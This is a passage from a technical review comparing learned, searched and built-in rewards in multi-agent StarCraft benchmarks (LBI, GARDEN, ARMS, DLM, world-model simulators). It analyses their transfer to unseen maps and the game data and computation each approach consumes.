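LBI's win rates on the hardest maps were low. It won 83% of battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which was in its training data, but only 22% when the enemy had one more Zealot. On 3s2z_vs_2s3z, where both armies have five units, it won 18%. Some of these battles may just be hard to win. Liu and colleagues didn't report how often a team trained in the real game would win them, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from imperfect transfer.

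### MADT is a weak yardstick

The lead over MADT would be better evidence for learned rewards if MADT were a strong example of policy transfer. *Offline Pre-trained Multi-Agent Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced MADT, emphasizes fast adaptation to new tasks. The method first learns from recordings and then continues training in the new task, but a zero-shot test omits this second stage.

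More recent policies transfer much better. *DLM* (Zhang, Cheng and He, 2026) describes each agent's observation in words and fine-tunes a language model with about a billion parameters to reply with the recorded action. The description can list any number of units, whereas a conventional network expects an input of fixed size. In a second stage, the model receives a larger reward for choosing the recorded action when the rest of that battle went well, and a penalty for choosing impossible actions.

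Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting policies on eleven tasks that they had excluded from training. The table gives win rates in percent for six of them and the average for all eleven:

| Unseen task | MADT | DLM, imitation only | DLM, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| 8m | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| 25m | 57 | 98 | 99 |
| SMACv2, five Protoss units | 0 | 59 | 67 |
| SMACv2, five Terran units | 0 | 64 | 79 |
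| SMACv2, five Zerg units | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Average of all eleven | 40 | 75 | 81 |

Imitation without any reward won nearly twice as many battles as MADT. DLM and LBI were tested on different maps, and several of DLM's were easy, so these figures don't show which method is better. But a different way of imitating improved results by 35 points, more than LBI's 25-point lead over MADT, so that lead is weak evidence that a reward transfers better than a policy.

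How well policies transfer also depends on how close the new task is to the training tasks. *MARL-GPT* (2026) reports that a single model could handle SMACv2 battles with more agents if its training data included tasks with similar numbers of agents, but that models trained only on teams of five had difficulty with battles of seven or ten per side. *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) keeps the new tasks close to the training tasks by training on three tasks from a set, such as battles between marines, and testing on the rest of that set.

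### The built-in reward on unseen maps

Liu and colleagues also repeated their reward swap inside LBI on four unseen maps: 3s5z_vs_3s7z, 3s4z, 1c_vs_32zg and 1c3s7z. This tests the reward more directly than the comparison with MADT does, because both teams of agents train in the same simulator.

| Version | Built-in return on unseen maps | Drop from the training maps |
|---|---|---|
| LBI with its learned reward | 18.54 ± 1.49 | 0.93 |
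| Without the pull towards recorded play | 17.46 ± 2.01 | 1.36 |
| Without the penalty on large rewards | 14.75 ± 1.67 | 3.10 |
| LBI with SMAC's built-in reward | 14.07 ± 2.79 | 2.61 |
| Learned reward without either safeguard | 9.83 ± 1.46 | 2.52 |

The learned reward led by 4.47 points in the unseen scenarios, compared with 2.79 on the training maps. This is the best evidence that LBI's reward is useful in new battles.

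However, nearly all of this lead depends on the penalty on large rewards. Without it, the learned reward is only 0.68 points ahead of the built-in one, far less than the spread between runs. Removing the penalty lowered the score by 3.79 points on the unseen maps but only 1.62 on the training maps. The simulator probably makes more errors on maps it wasn't trained on, and the penalty reduces what a team can gain by exploiting them. Because only the learned reward had this penalty, the experiment may have measured the effect of the penalty more than the effect of learning the reward.

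The return is again a weak indicator of how often a method wins. On the three of these maps for which Liu and colleagues report win rates, LBI won an average of 56% of battles, although its return in the ablation was 18.54 out of 20. If we ignore recovering enemies, the built-in reward's return of 14.07 is compatible with any win rate from 0% to 70%.

### GARDEN: a frozen reward program

Errors in a simulator can't affect reward transfer, because the new agents practise in the real game. Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, carried out such a test in SMAX and in the cooking game Overcooked. The reward is a computer program that a language model writes. At every step, the program receives the state, the agents' actions, the next state, the task reward and a small memory of the episode so far. It returns a value $\rho_{i,t}$ for each agent, which then trains on

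$$r_{i,t} = r^{\text{task}}_t + \lambda\,\rho_{i,t}$$

In SMAX, the task reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The program replaces the points that SMAX gives for damage by default.

The program doesn't have to be potential-based, so nothing guarantees that it preserves the best policy. If it gave an agent a value of 1 at every step, a battle of 100 steps would earn as much as a win. Urgun relies on testing to eliminate bad programs:

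1. Teams train on the built-in reward in three development battles: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and a randomized SMACv2 battle with five units per side.
2. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, examines the game's code, recorded battles, learning curves and trained networks. It can write its own analysis programs and train up to two teams on draft rewards.
3. The model submits a finished reward program. New teams train on it in all three development battles, and their win rates determine its score.
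4. The search produces two programs in each of three generations. From the second generation on, the model can use the results of earlier ones.
5. A fixed rule selects one of the six programs, which Urgun then freezes.

The selection rule picks the program that improves win rates the most, on average, over the built-in reward. Suppose program A changes the win rates in three battles by +80, 0 and −5 percentage points, and program B changes them by +25, +25 and +20. The rule picks A because its average is 25 and B's is 23.3, although B helps in every battle. A program that scores well in development therefore may not transfer well.

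For the test, Urgun trained ten new teams per reward in each of two battles that the search had not used. All teams started from random behaviour, learned with MAPPO and played about five million steps. One battle was 10m_vs_11m, and the other was a randomized SMACv2 battle with ten units per side. The table gives win rates in percent, including two simpler ways of searching for a reward:

| Training reward | 10m_vs_11m | SMACv2, ten units | Mean |
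|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX's built-in reward | 27.3 | 74.6 | 51.0 |
| Eureka-inspired search | 87.6 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Search with fixed diagnostics | 91.2 | 77.1 | 84.2 |
| GARDEN | 96.1 | 83.6 | 89.9 |

GARDEN's reward was clearly better than the built-in one in both battles. Most of the gain in the mean comes from 10m_vs_11m, where all three searches more than tripled the built-in reward's win rate, so even a fairly simple search could evidently find a much better reward for that battle. The 9-point gain in the randomized battle is smaller but still large compared with the variation between teams.

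A second program, written for Overcooked, raised the return from delivered dishes by 58.2% and 52.5% in two new kitchens. Individual credit alone probably doesn't explain these gains, because Overcooked already gives a reward to the individual cook who completes an intermediate step, such as putting an ingredient into a pot.

### Eureka-style search

*Eureka* (2023) introduced the basic method for using a language model to search for reward functions. The model reads the environment's code and a task description, then writes several reward functions. Each function is used to train an agent, which is scored by a separate measure of success. The best function and feedback on its training go into the prompt for the next batch.

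Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. They describe this as zero-shot generalization across tasks, although each task got its own search and reward, so only the language model's ability to write rewards carried over. They acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents remain limited.

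Urgun's small Eureka-inspired search, with only six candidates, refined the best program from the previous generation using standard feedback on the task and the parts of the reward. The other comparison gave the language model fixed reports on returns, learning curves and similar statistics. The model could not examine recorded battles or run its own analyses in either case.

In the randomized ten-unit battle, the Eureka-inspired reward did 3.8 percentage points worse than SMAX's default. This difference is just under twice its standard error, so it could be chance. Still, the same program had added 60 points in 10m_vs_11m, which shows how unevenly a searched reward can transfer.

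### Searching for a reward instead of fitting one

Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that explains recorded play, GARDEN searches for one that produces winning teams. It needs no expert, and the quality of recorded play doesn't limit how well a team trained on its reward can play. LIIR also adjusts rewards according to their effect on the team's results, but it considers the effect of only one policy update, whereas GARDEN scores a program after a complete training run.

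However, the search needs the game's code, a clear measure of success and many training runs in the real game. In principle, a reward fitted to recordings needs none of these. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) argue that simulated practice is easier to obtain than expert demonstrations, which require several agents to act well together. Their method, a forerunner of GARDEN, also selected reward programs by task return. But they tested each program only in the Overcooked kitchen the language model had written it for, so their results don't show whether it would transfer.

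People can also read and revise a program. During GARDEN's development, a team trained on one draft won only 22 of 256 battles (8.6%) on 5m_vs_6m. The language model examined the recordings and found missed opportunities to fire. It removed the penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and changed several other terms. A new team trained on the revised draft won 238 battles (93.0%).

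This fits the *UneVEn* result that a heavy penalty for the team's own losses can make attacking seem unprofitable. But only one team was trained on each draft, and so many terms changed at once that we can't attribute the improvement to the penalties alone.

GARDEN's reward is closer to automated hand design than to a learned reward in the usual sense, because no step fits a function's parameters to data. The experiment shows that a written rule can be much better than SMAX's default reward and can work in new battles, but not that a neural network fitted to demonstrations would do the same.

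### How far GARDEN's results go

Urgun ran only one search per condition. The ten teams per battle show how much results vary between teams trained on the same program, but not how much they would vary if the language model wrote another program. A second search could plausibly reverse GARDEN's average lead of 5.7 points over the search with fixed diagnostics. It is much less likely to erase the 69-point gain over the built-in reward in 10m_vs_11m, especially since two other searches also produced large gains there.

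The held-out battles were also not entirely new. Urgun had looked at one of them in pilot experiments before fixing the split, so he calls the study "pilot-informed" rather than blind. The language model had no access to the held-out battles, but the pilot could have influenced the choice of battles or the training budget. The held-out battle 10m_vs_11m is also a larger version of 5m_vs_6m, which was in the development set.

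Training stopped at five million steps, so we can't tell whether the built-in reward limits how well teams can play or only makes them learn more slowly. A few million steps can matter a great deal in SMAX, as ICRL's late improvement on 2s3z showed. Longer training on the built-in reward might close part of the gap.

The built-in baseline for Overcooked may be weaker than usual. The standard settings gradually reduce the points for intermediate steps during training, but Urgun kept them constant so that both rewards followed the same schedule.

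### ARMS: a learned reward and a transferred policy

Abboud and Gal tested their method, ARMS (Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems), on far more new scenarios. Their agents move around a grid with obstacles. Each agent must reach a goal without colliding with the others, then gets a new one. A route planner marks the way on the agent's local map. The agent earns 0.01 for each marked cell it enters, but receives these points in one sum every 20 steps, which makes the reward sparse.

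ARMS learns a denser reward from this delayed one. It alternates between two phases:

1. The agents practise with the current learned reward, and ARMS stores segments of 16 steps from their play.
2. ARMS compares pairs of segments by how much delayed reward they contain. It then adjusts the learned reward with the Bradley–Terry model so that the better segment gets the higher total.

The reward network, which all agents share, takes one agent's observation as input and assigns a value to each of that agent's five possible actions. The rankings are noisy because game rewards come every 20 steps, so about one segment in five contains none, however well the agent moved.

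Abboud and Gal extend to multiple agents the single-agent result about rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order. If two rewards give the same ranking for every agent, each agent has the same best responses to its teammates under both, so the Nash equilibria are the same. A network trained on noisy rankings will satisfy this condition only approximately.

The agents trained on a single map and then played 50 others, 40 random and 10 maze-like. They didn't learn anything new on those maps, so this is policy transfer. The learned reward helped train the agents but wasn't used on the new maps. The route planner makes the transfer easier because the agents don't have to find their own way through an unfamiliar map.

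The table shows the average number of collisions per time step on the 50 new maps for agents trained with IPPO. The potential-based shaping used the distance to the goal.

| Agents | Delayed reward only | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 2.88 | 2.96 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 7.77 | 6.62 | 4.27 |

With 32 agents, ARMS reduced collisions by 45% compared with the delayed reward alone. Its agents also generally collected the original reward faster on the new maps.

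Neither measure shows that the agents reached more goals. An agent can earn points by repeatedly stepping off a marked cell and back onto it, without making progress toward a goal. With little random exploration, ARMS agents learned to do this on the training map. A team of 16 collected 2,156 points of original reward during training, compared with 1,213 without shaping, but reached only about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps.

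More exploration raised the number of goals reached to about eight per episode, still only one for every two agents. The agents in the collision test trained with this higher exploration setting. Abboud and Gal report the rate of reaching goals only for ARMS and only on the training map, so some of the reduction in collisions could come from agents that move back and forth instead of travelling through the crowd.

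## How much data each approach uses

"Sample-efficient" generally means that a method reaches a given level of play with little data, but researchers measure the data differently. A learned reward can seem to need a little data or a lot, depending on which games they count.

### New play, total play and computing time

- *New play* is the number of steps that the final team plays in the real game while it trains.
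- *Total play* adds all the other game steps behind the result, such as those for training the experts, recording their demonstrations, and learning or searching for the reward.
- *Computing time* includes simulated steps, which need no games but may keep expensive processors busy for a long time.

In all three, a step is one joint action of the whole team, so a step in which five marines act counts once. *MA-JEPA* follows the usual convention of counting only steps in the real game toward the budget, not simulated steps or test battles.

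The first two counts differ even in small experiments. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* introduced MA-DAAC, a version of MA-AIRL that needs fewer games. MA-AIRL learns only from games that the current policies just played, while MA-DAAC stores old games in a buffer and repeatedly trains both the policies and the discriminators on them. Old games no longer represent the current policies exactly, but MA-DAAC skips the usual correction for this without apparent harm.

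MA-DAAC needed fewer games than MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL to approach the experts' scores, both in the particle worlds and in Rover Tower, where up to 16 agents work in pairs and a stationary tower guides a rover to its goal. In Rover Tower, its advantage was greatest when demonstrations were scarce. With 50 demonstrations, it led MA-GAIL by two to six times as much as MA-AIRL did, but with 200 demonstrations and eight agents, it had almost no lead.

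An episode in these tasks lasts 25 steps, so even 200 demonstrations contain only 5,000 steps. The whole experiment used far more. The table gives the figures for one of the smaller tasks:

| Stage | Episodes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training the experts on the true reward | 50,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Recording demonstrations | At most 200 | 5,000 |
| Learning the reward | 50,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Training new agents on the learned reward | 50,000 | 1,250,000 |

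New play takes 1.25 million steps, the same number used to train the experts, and total play comes to 3.75 million. MA-DAAC made the third stage more efficient, but the experts still had to learn from the true reward first.

The same experiments cast doubt on using correlation with the true reward to test learned rewards. Agents could reach expert-like scores with a learned reward even when that correlation was weak, and the experiments did not reproduce the high correlations that Yu and colleagues had reported for MA-AIRL.

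### Learning before Interaction's learning curves

Liu and colleagues compared LBI with seven methods that learn from SMAC's built-in reward by playing the real game: QMIX, its variant CW-QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO, MAVEN, RODE and EMC. They plotted win rates on eight maps over 2 million steps, or 5 million on 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor. They report that LBI was significantly more sample-efficient.

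The horizontal axis is labelled "Timesteps" for every method, but the seven online methods take those steps in StarCraft II, while LBI's new team takes them in the learned simulator. LBI's team therefore needs no new play in StarCraft II, and this saving comes entirely from the simulator.

LBI's team also seems to need fewer practice steps, simulated or not. The learned reward may be one reason, since it credits each agent separately. But LBI also pulls the team towards a cloned expert policy, which directs it to sensible actions from the start, while the online learners have to discover these actions. On the three hardest maps, most of the online learners also reduced random exploration only gradually over the first million steps, which may have delayed their progress.

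Liu and colleagues ran LBI with the built-in reward for their reward ablation but report only its final returns. A learning curve for that version would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the rest of the method.

### What the recordings cost

LBI's simulator and reward depend on 50,000 recorded battles on each of ten maps, or 500,000 in total. Liu and colleagues don't give the average length of a battle, but assuming 40 steps, the length of their example simulations, each map's recordings contain 2 million steps. The 70-step time limit on 5m_vs_6m caps that map's recordings at 3.5 million steps. Winning on 3s_vs_5z takes at least 100 steps, so its recordings contain closer to 5 million. Counting 5 million steps for 3s_vs_5z and 2 million for each of the other nine maps gives a total of about 23 million.

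The recordings contain close to the amount of data that online learning uses. On most of the eight maps compared, they contain about 2 million steps, which was the budget for one online run. On the three hardest maps, they contain fewer steps than the online budget of 5 million, but more than a tenth as many.

The recorded teams also had to learn to play, which they did with EMC and IIE. EMC is one of the seven online methods in the comparison. If one expert team per map trained for as many steps as the online learners, the eight maps would require 25 million steps of expert training and about 19 million steps of recording. LBI would then need about 44 million steps of play in total, compared with 25 million for training EMC. LBI would need less play than EMC only if its experts trained for much less time than EMC did in the comparison.

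The ten recorded maps also have little need for a new team, because the existing expert teams play about as well. LBI can therefore save data only on new maps, where it can train a team without playing any real battles. An online learner might need 2 million steps for each new map. At that rate, LBI would need about 12 new maps to save as much data as the recordings took, or about 26 if the experts' training is also counted.

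This estimate favors LBI because it assumes the resulting teams are equally good. LBI's teams won only 59% of battles on average on the new maps, and an online learner might reach the same level in fewer than 2 million steps on the easier ones. On the other hand, LBI may need far fewer than 50,000 battles per map, but Liu and colleagues didn't test smaller collections.

### Simulators that use the built-in reward

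Other researchers have trained teams in learned simulators while keeping the game's own reward. Their results are a rough control for LBI, because any reduction in the number of real games needed can't come from replacing the hand-designed reward with a learned one. The simulators do learn to predict the reward, but they are trained to match the values the game computes.

MATWM, the system by Deihim and colleagues, starts from random play. After every step in the real game, it updates its simulator and then trains the agents on short simulated continuations of recorded moments, so one real step can support many simulated ones. MATWM won 96% of battles on 2s_vs_1sc after 50,000 real steps, compared with 18% for MAPPO and 8% for QMIX. Across 12 maps, it averaged 61%, with 50,000 steps on the easier maps and 200,000 on the harder ones. The three methods without a simulator averaged between 17%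 and 24%.

*Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier system, MARIE, which predicts each agent's observations separately but adds a summary of what all the agents are seeing and doing. MA-JEPA, from September 2026, predicts a compressed representation of each agent's next observation rather than reconstructing the observation itself, so it may avoid modelling irrelevant details.

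The results for 2s_vs_1sc from the three papers show how much such comparisons depend on the budget. The figures are win rates in percent, medians in the first two columns and means in the third:

| Method | 50,000 steps, MATWM paper | 100,000 steps, MARIE paper | 100,000 steps, MA-JEPA paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATWM | 96 | – | – |
| MARIE | 90 | 100 | – |
| MA-JEPA | – | – | 97 |
| MAPPO | 18 | 100 | 100 |
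| QMIX | 8 | 0 | 14 |

On this map, MAPPO was far behind at 50,000 steps but reached a perfect score within another 50,000, so the simulator saves less than 100,000 steps compared with MAPPO. Deihim and colleagues chose the smaller budget because many methods reach 100% with the larger one.

The reduction in data is probably much larger on hard maps. MA-JEPA won 78% of battles on 2c_vs_64zg after 200,000 steps and 66% on corridor after 400,000. MAPPO and QMIX won no battles on either map after the same number of steps.

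A simulator doesn't guarantee efficient learning. MBVD, an older method that also uses one, averaged only 17% in Deihim and colleagues' tests, no better than MAPPO. MA-JEPA's results also varied a lot on 3s_vs_4z and 3s_vs_5z, which require kiting. This may be because its imagined sequences last only five steps, too short to cover the whole manoeuvre.

Five of LBI's training maps also appear in these papers. The next table compares LBI with the highest win rate that any of the three simulators reached on each map in its own paper. The recorded steps are the estimates above, which exclude the experts' training.

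| Map | LBI's win rate | Recorded steps behind LBI | Simulator with built-in reward | Real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 95% | About 2 million | 84% (MARIE) | 100,000 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 71% | About 2 million | 78% (MA-JEPA) | 200,000 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 93% | About 5 million | 89% (MARIE) | 200,000 |
| corridor | 87% | About 2 million | 66% (MA-JEPA) | 400,000 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 88% | About 2 million | 46% (MATWM) | 200,000 |

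On 2c_vs_64zg and 3s_vs_5z, a simulator with the built-in reward did about as well as LBI while using a tenth or less of the game data and no experts. On 1c3s5z, MARIE was 11 points behind LBI with about a twentieth of the data. On corridor and 5m_vs_6m, LBI won many more battles, but it also had at least five times as much data. The comparison is rough, because the papers may use different versions of the game and picking the best simulator for each map favors the built-in reward. MARIE's 89% is also unreliable, because its runs varied widely and Deihim and colleagues list only 66% for MARIE on the same map with the same budget.

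A team can learn from very little real play even without a learned reward, so some of the efficiency that seems to come from LBI's reward may come from its simulator.

Simulators reduce the number of games needed for training but require more computation. Zhang and colleagues note that MARIE becomes much slower when predicting far ahead, because it generates every observation piece by piece. Liu and colleagues used eight A800 graphics processors and acknowledge that training a team in LBI's simulator still takes considerable time, which is too long for applications that must respond immediately, such as chatbots.

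### What GARDEN's search costs

GARDEN's search plays a large number of real games before the final team starts training. Each training run in Urgun's experiments lasted 4,997,120 steps, or about 5 million. The SMAX search consisted of these runs:

| Purpose | Runs | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Testing six reward programs in three development battles | 18 | 90 million |
| Trial runs on draft programs, at most two per program | Up to 12 | Up to 60 million |
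| Built-in reward in the three development battles, one run each | 3 | 15 million |
| Total | 21 to 33 | 105 to 165 million |

The total could be slightly below the upper figure, because Urgun reused a trial run when it exactly matched a required test. A new team then needs another 5 million steps in its own battle. For a single new battle, this approach therefore takes 22 to 34 times as much play as training a team once on the built-in reward.

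GARDEN and the two simpler searches had the same limits on programs and trial runs. GARDEN did better than both but used the language model more, making 155 calls with 15.0 million input tokens, while the search with fixed diagnostics made 18 calls and used about 3.5 million tokens.

A reusable reward can repay the search if it lets later teams learn faster. Let $C$ be the cost of the search, $B$ the number of steps a team needs to reach some win rate with the built-in reward, and $G$ the number it needs with the new reward. The search pays for itself after $n$ teams, where

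$$n = \frac{C}{B - G}$$

Urgun trained all teams for the same number of steps, so the experiments don't reveal $B$. In the table, $G$ is 5 million and $B$ varies:

| Steps needed with the built-in reward | Saving per team | Teams needed to repay 105 million steps | Teams needed to repay 165 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 million | 2.5 million | 42 | 66 |
| 10 million | 5 million | 21 | 33 |
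| 20 million | 15 million | 7 | 11 |
| 50 million | 45 million | 3 | 4 |

If each new scenario needs only one team, the number of new scenarios required equals the number of teams. Researchers who train ten teams per scenario, as Urgun did for the final test, would need only a tenth as many scenarios to offset the extra steps. With a saving of 5 million steps per team, three or four scenarios would be enough.

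The calculation assumes that the saving is the same in every scenario, which is unlikely. GARDEN's reward raised the win rate by 69 percentage points in one held-out battle and by 9 in the other, so the saving was probably much larger in the first. It also assumes that the built-in reward eventually reaches the same win rate. If it never does, no number of extra steps could replace the search, and the question is whether the better team justifies the resources the search uses. The calculation also leaves out the language model's computation.

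If a user only wants to match what the built-in reward achieves in 5 million steps, each new team saves less than 5 million steps, because it still needs some training. Saving as many steps as the search used would take more than 21 teams if trial runs are excluded, and more than 33 if all of them are included.

The search looks better if the alternative is to design a new reward for every scenario. A separate search with six programs, 12 trial runs and one baseline run would take 19 runs per scenario. Two such searches would take 38 runs, more than the 33 that GARDEN needed for a reward that works in several battles.

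### When a learned reward saves data

The case for a learned reward is clearest when good recordings already exist. DeepMind needed no new play to obtain AlphaStar's 971,000 human games because people had already played them for their own reasons. Learning a reward from such recordings adds little to total play, particularly if the new team can practise in a simulator. However, behaviour cloning and offline methods can use the same recordings without any new games, so the learned reward still has to produce a better team than those methods do.

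A learned reward can also save data when it is reused across many related tasks. SMAC's damage formula also works on new maps, so the learned reward saves data only if the tasks are similar enough for it to make each new team learn faster than it would with the formula. A laboratory that trains hundreds of teams on variants of the same battle could easily save more data than GARDEN's search used, but one that needs a single team for 5m_vs_6m could not.

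Using less data matters more when a game is slow or expensive to run. If each step involves physical robots, playing 100 million steps to search for a reward is not feasible, but collecting 50 good demonstrations may be. A simulator that predicts the built-in reward is then a strong alternative, provided that sensors can measure that reward. If people can demonstrate the task but can't easily write down a score for it, learning the reward may be the only practical choice.

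Searching for a reward is more practical when games take little computation to simulate. SMAX runs many battles in parallel on a graphics processor, and Urgun ran all the experiments on a single one. In that setting, running 165 million steps may take less effort than assembling a set of expert recordings, and computing time is a more useful measure than the number of games.
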